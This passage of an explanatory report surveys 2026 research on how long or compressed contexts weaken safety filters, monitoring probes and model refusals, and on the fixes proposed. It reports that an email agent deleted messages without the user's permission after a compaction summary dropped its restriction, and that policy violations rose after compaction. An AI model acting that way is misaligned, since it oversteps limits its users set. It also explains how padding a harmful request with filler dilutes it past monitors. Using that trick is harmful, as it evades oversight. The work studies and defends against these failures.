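(At the longest length, 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs were unreadable, and the researchers counted these as errors.)

The Ottawa study used Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma as its safety judges. Researchers who give such a judge a long document along with the answer could easily mistake harm the judge missed for safe behaviour.

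The filters might fail because the text is long or because the harmful part is such a small share of it. The researchers call the second effect dilution, and measure the harmful share as:

s = harmful words ÷ total words

A 100-word harmful request makes up 40% of a 250-word text but only 0.3% of a 32,000-word one, so adding length also dilutes the request. A second set of long texts separates the two effects by repeating the request until it fills the whole text.

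The catch rate fell from 76.0% to 25.1% with harmless filler (50.9 points) and from 85.4% to 67.5% with the harmful text repeated (17.9 points). Dilution therefore seems to account for about two thirds of the loss with filler. The true effect of length could be somewhat larger than 17.9 points, because each repetition also gives the filter another chance to detect the harm.

The remedy is to cut the text into chunks of 64 to 512 words, run the filter on each and flag the whole text if any chunk is flagged. A harmful request then makes up a large share of at least one chunk. The researchers chose the chunk size according to the length of the text and scored six filters on a measure that counts both missed harm and false alarms. As texts got longer, the average score fell from 82.7 to 40.2 without chunking, but only from 85.0 to 79.4 with it.

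Chunking costs more computing and creates more opportunities for false alarms. A text of 32,768 words contains 128 chunks of 256 words. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless chunks (an invented rate) and its errors were independent, the chance of flagging a harmless document would be:

1 − 0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 72%

The main test understates this problem because the researchers had removed every Wikipedia passage that any of their filters flagged, and a company's security manual would contain such passages. The method still improved average scores by 12 to 24 points when the filler was chat logs, computer code or Chinese text. However, it can't catch a request split across chunks if each part looks harmless on its own, and the models themselves also did badly on these requests.

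In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found the same problem at far greater lengths. They tested probes, which are small filters that need little compute and monitor a model's internal state instead of its text. They hid requests for help with cyber-attacks in prompts of close to a million tokens, mostly computer code. A probe that averaged its readings over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of these requests, compared with 13.7% of short requests. The version they selected bases its result on the most suspicious short stretch of text, and it missed 3.0% of the hidden requests.

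A probe also has to avoid flagging harmless long prompts. Another design caught every long attack but wrongly flagged 82.1% of the harmless prompts, compared with 1.2% for the selected probe. When Gemini models were used as filters, 2.5 Flash missed 6.1% of the long attacks and the smaller Flash-Lite missed 55.4%. Google now uses probes based on this work in Gemini.

### Compressing the text

Long prompts take a lot of computation to process, so some systems compress them. One method uses an encoder, a separate model that converts a long text into a much shorter series of vectors (lists of numbers), which the main model receives in place of the words. Developers train the encoder to preserve meaning, usually by checking how well the original text can be rebuilt from the vectors.

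Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, found that compressing the context can make a model much less likely to refuse harmful requests. They tested two encoders, ICAE and ARC, on four older open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model refused when given 156 harmful requests.

| Model and encoder | Original request | Compressed request |
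|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% |

Refusals also fell for all four models on two standard sets of harmful requests. Compression largely preserved the meaning of the requests, and in one example Llama-3.1-8B understood a question about blackmail well enough to answer it. But tests of the two models that used ICAE showed that compression had weakened the refusal direction, the internal pattern associated with refusing. The encoder is trained to keep the content of a request, but not to keep whatever triggers a refusal.

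Their repair, called Memory Steering, adds the missing signal back. The researchers compressed each training request twice, once as written and once with the added words "(This violates your AI safety guidelines)". The average difference between the two versions, Δ, shows how a warning changes the compressed text. Before the model reads a new request, the software adjusts each list of numbers, m:

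new m = m + α × p × Δ

In this formula, p is a small classifier's estimate of how likely that part of the request is to be harmful, and α sets the strength. At the highest strength, Mistral-7B v0.2's refusal rate on HarmBench rose from 16.5% to 57.5%, which is its rate without compression. Refusals of harmless requests stayed near zero, but they rose considerably when p was left out. The method works only with encoders that always produce the same number of lists, so it can't repair ARC.

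This experiment points to a possible risk of compression more than it measures what happens in RAG. Nguyen and Lin compressed the user's entire request, whereas a typical system would compress the documents and leave the question as text, so the model might still recognise a harmful question. They also counted refusals without separately measuring how harmful the other answers were.

Another form of compression deletes part of the KV cache, the model's stored record of the text it has read. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, deleted about 70% of this record after Qwen2.5-3B had read a prompt with 2,048 tokens of filler. The refusal rate appeared to fall from 98.0% to 80.5% when measured by counting standard refusal phrases. A trained classifier found a rate of 99.0% before the deletion and 99.5% after, and a human reader agreed with the classifier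 in 53 of 56 disputed cases. The model was still refusing, but in different words. Nguyen and Lin used a model as their judge instead of counting phrases, so this mistake is unlikely to explain their result.

### When a summary drops the rules

Agents that work for hours often use a simpler form of compression called compaction, which replaces the conversation so far with a summary written by a model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user gave permission. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the restriction.

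Summaries of a long context are more likely to keep the goal than the limits on how to reach it. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Scores on standard tasks barely changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss the problem.

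In *Governance Decay*, Shiyang Chen (2026) tested seven models and found that compaction raised rule violations from 0% to 30%. The increase was 8.3 times as large for organisational policies as for basic safety norms, probably because models are trained on the norms but get the policies only from the prompt. After compaction, an airline's agent might therefore still refuse to help with fraud but issue a large refund without the required manager's approval.

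Keeping the rules outside the summary and adding them back in full reduced violations to zero in most of Chen's tests and took about 47 tokens. This may not always be enough, since when Wang and colleagues repeated the restriction to the email agent after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions.
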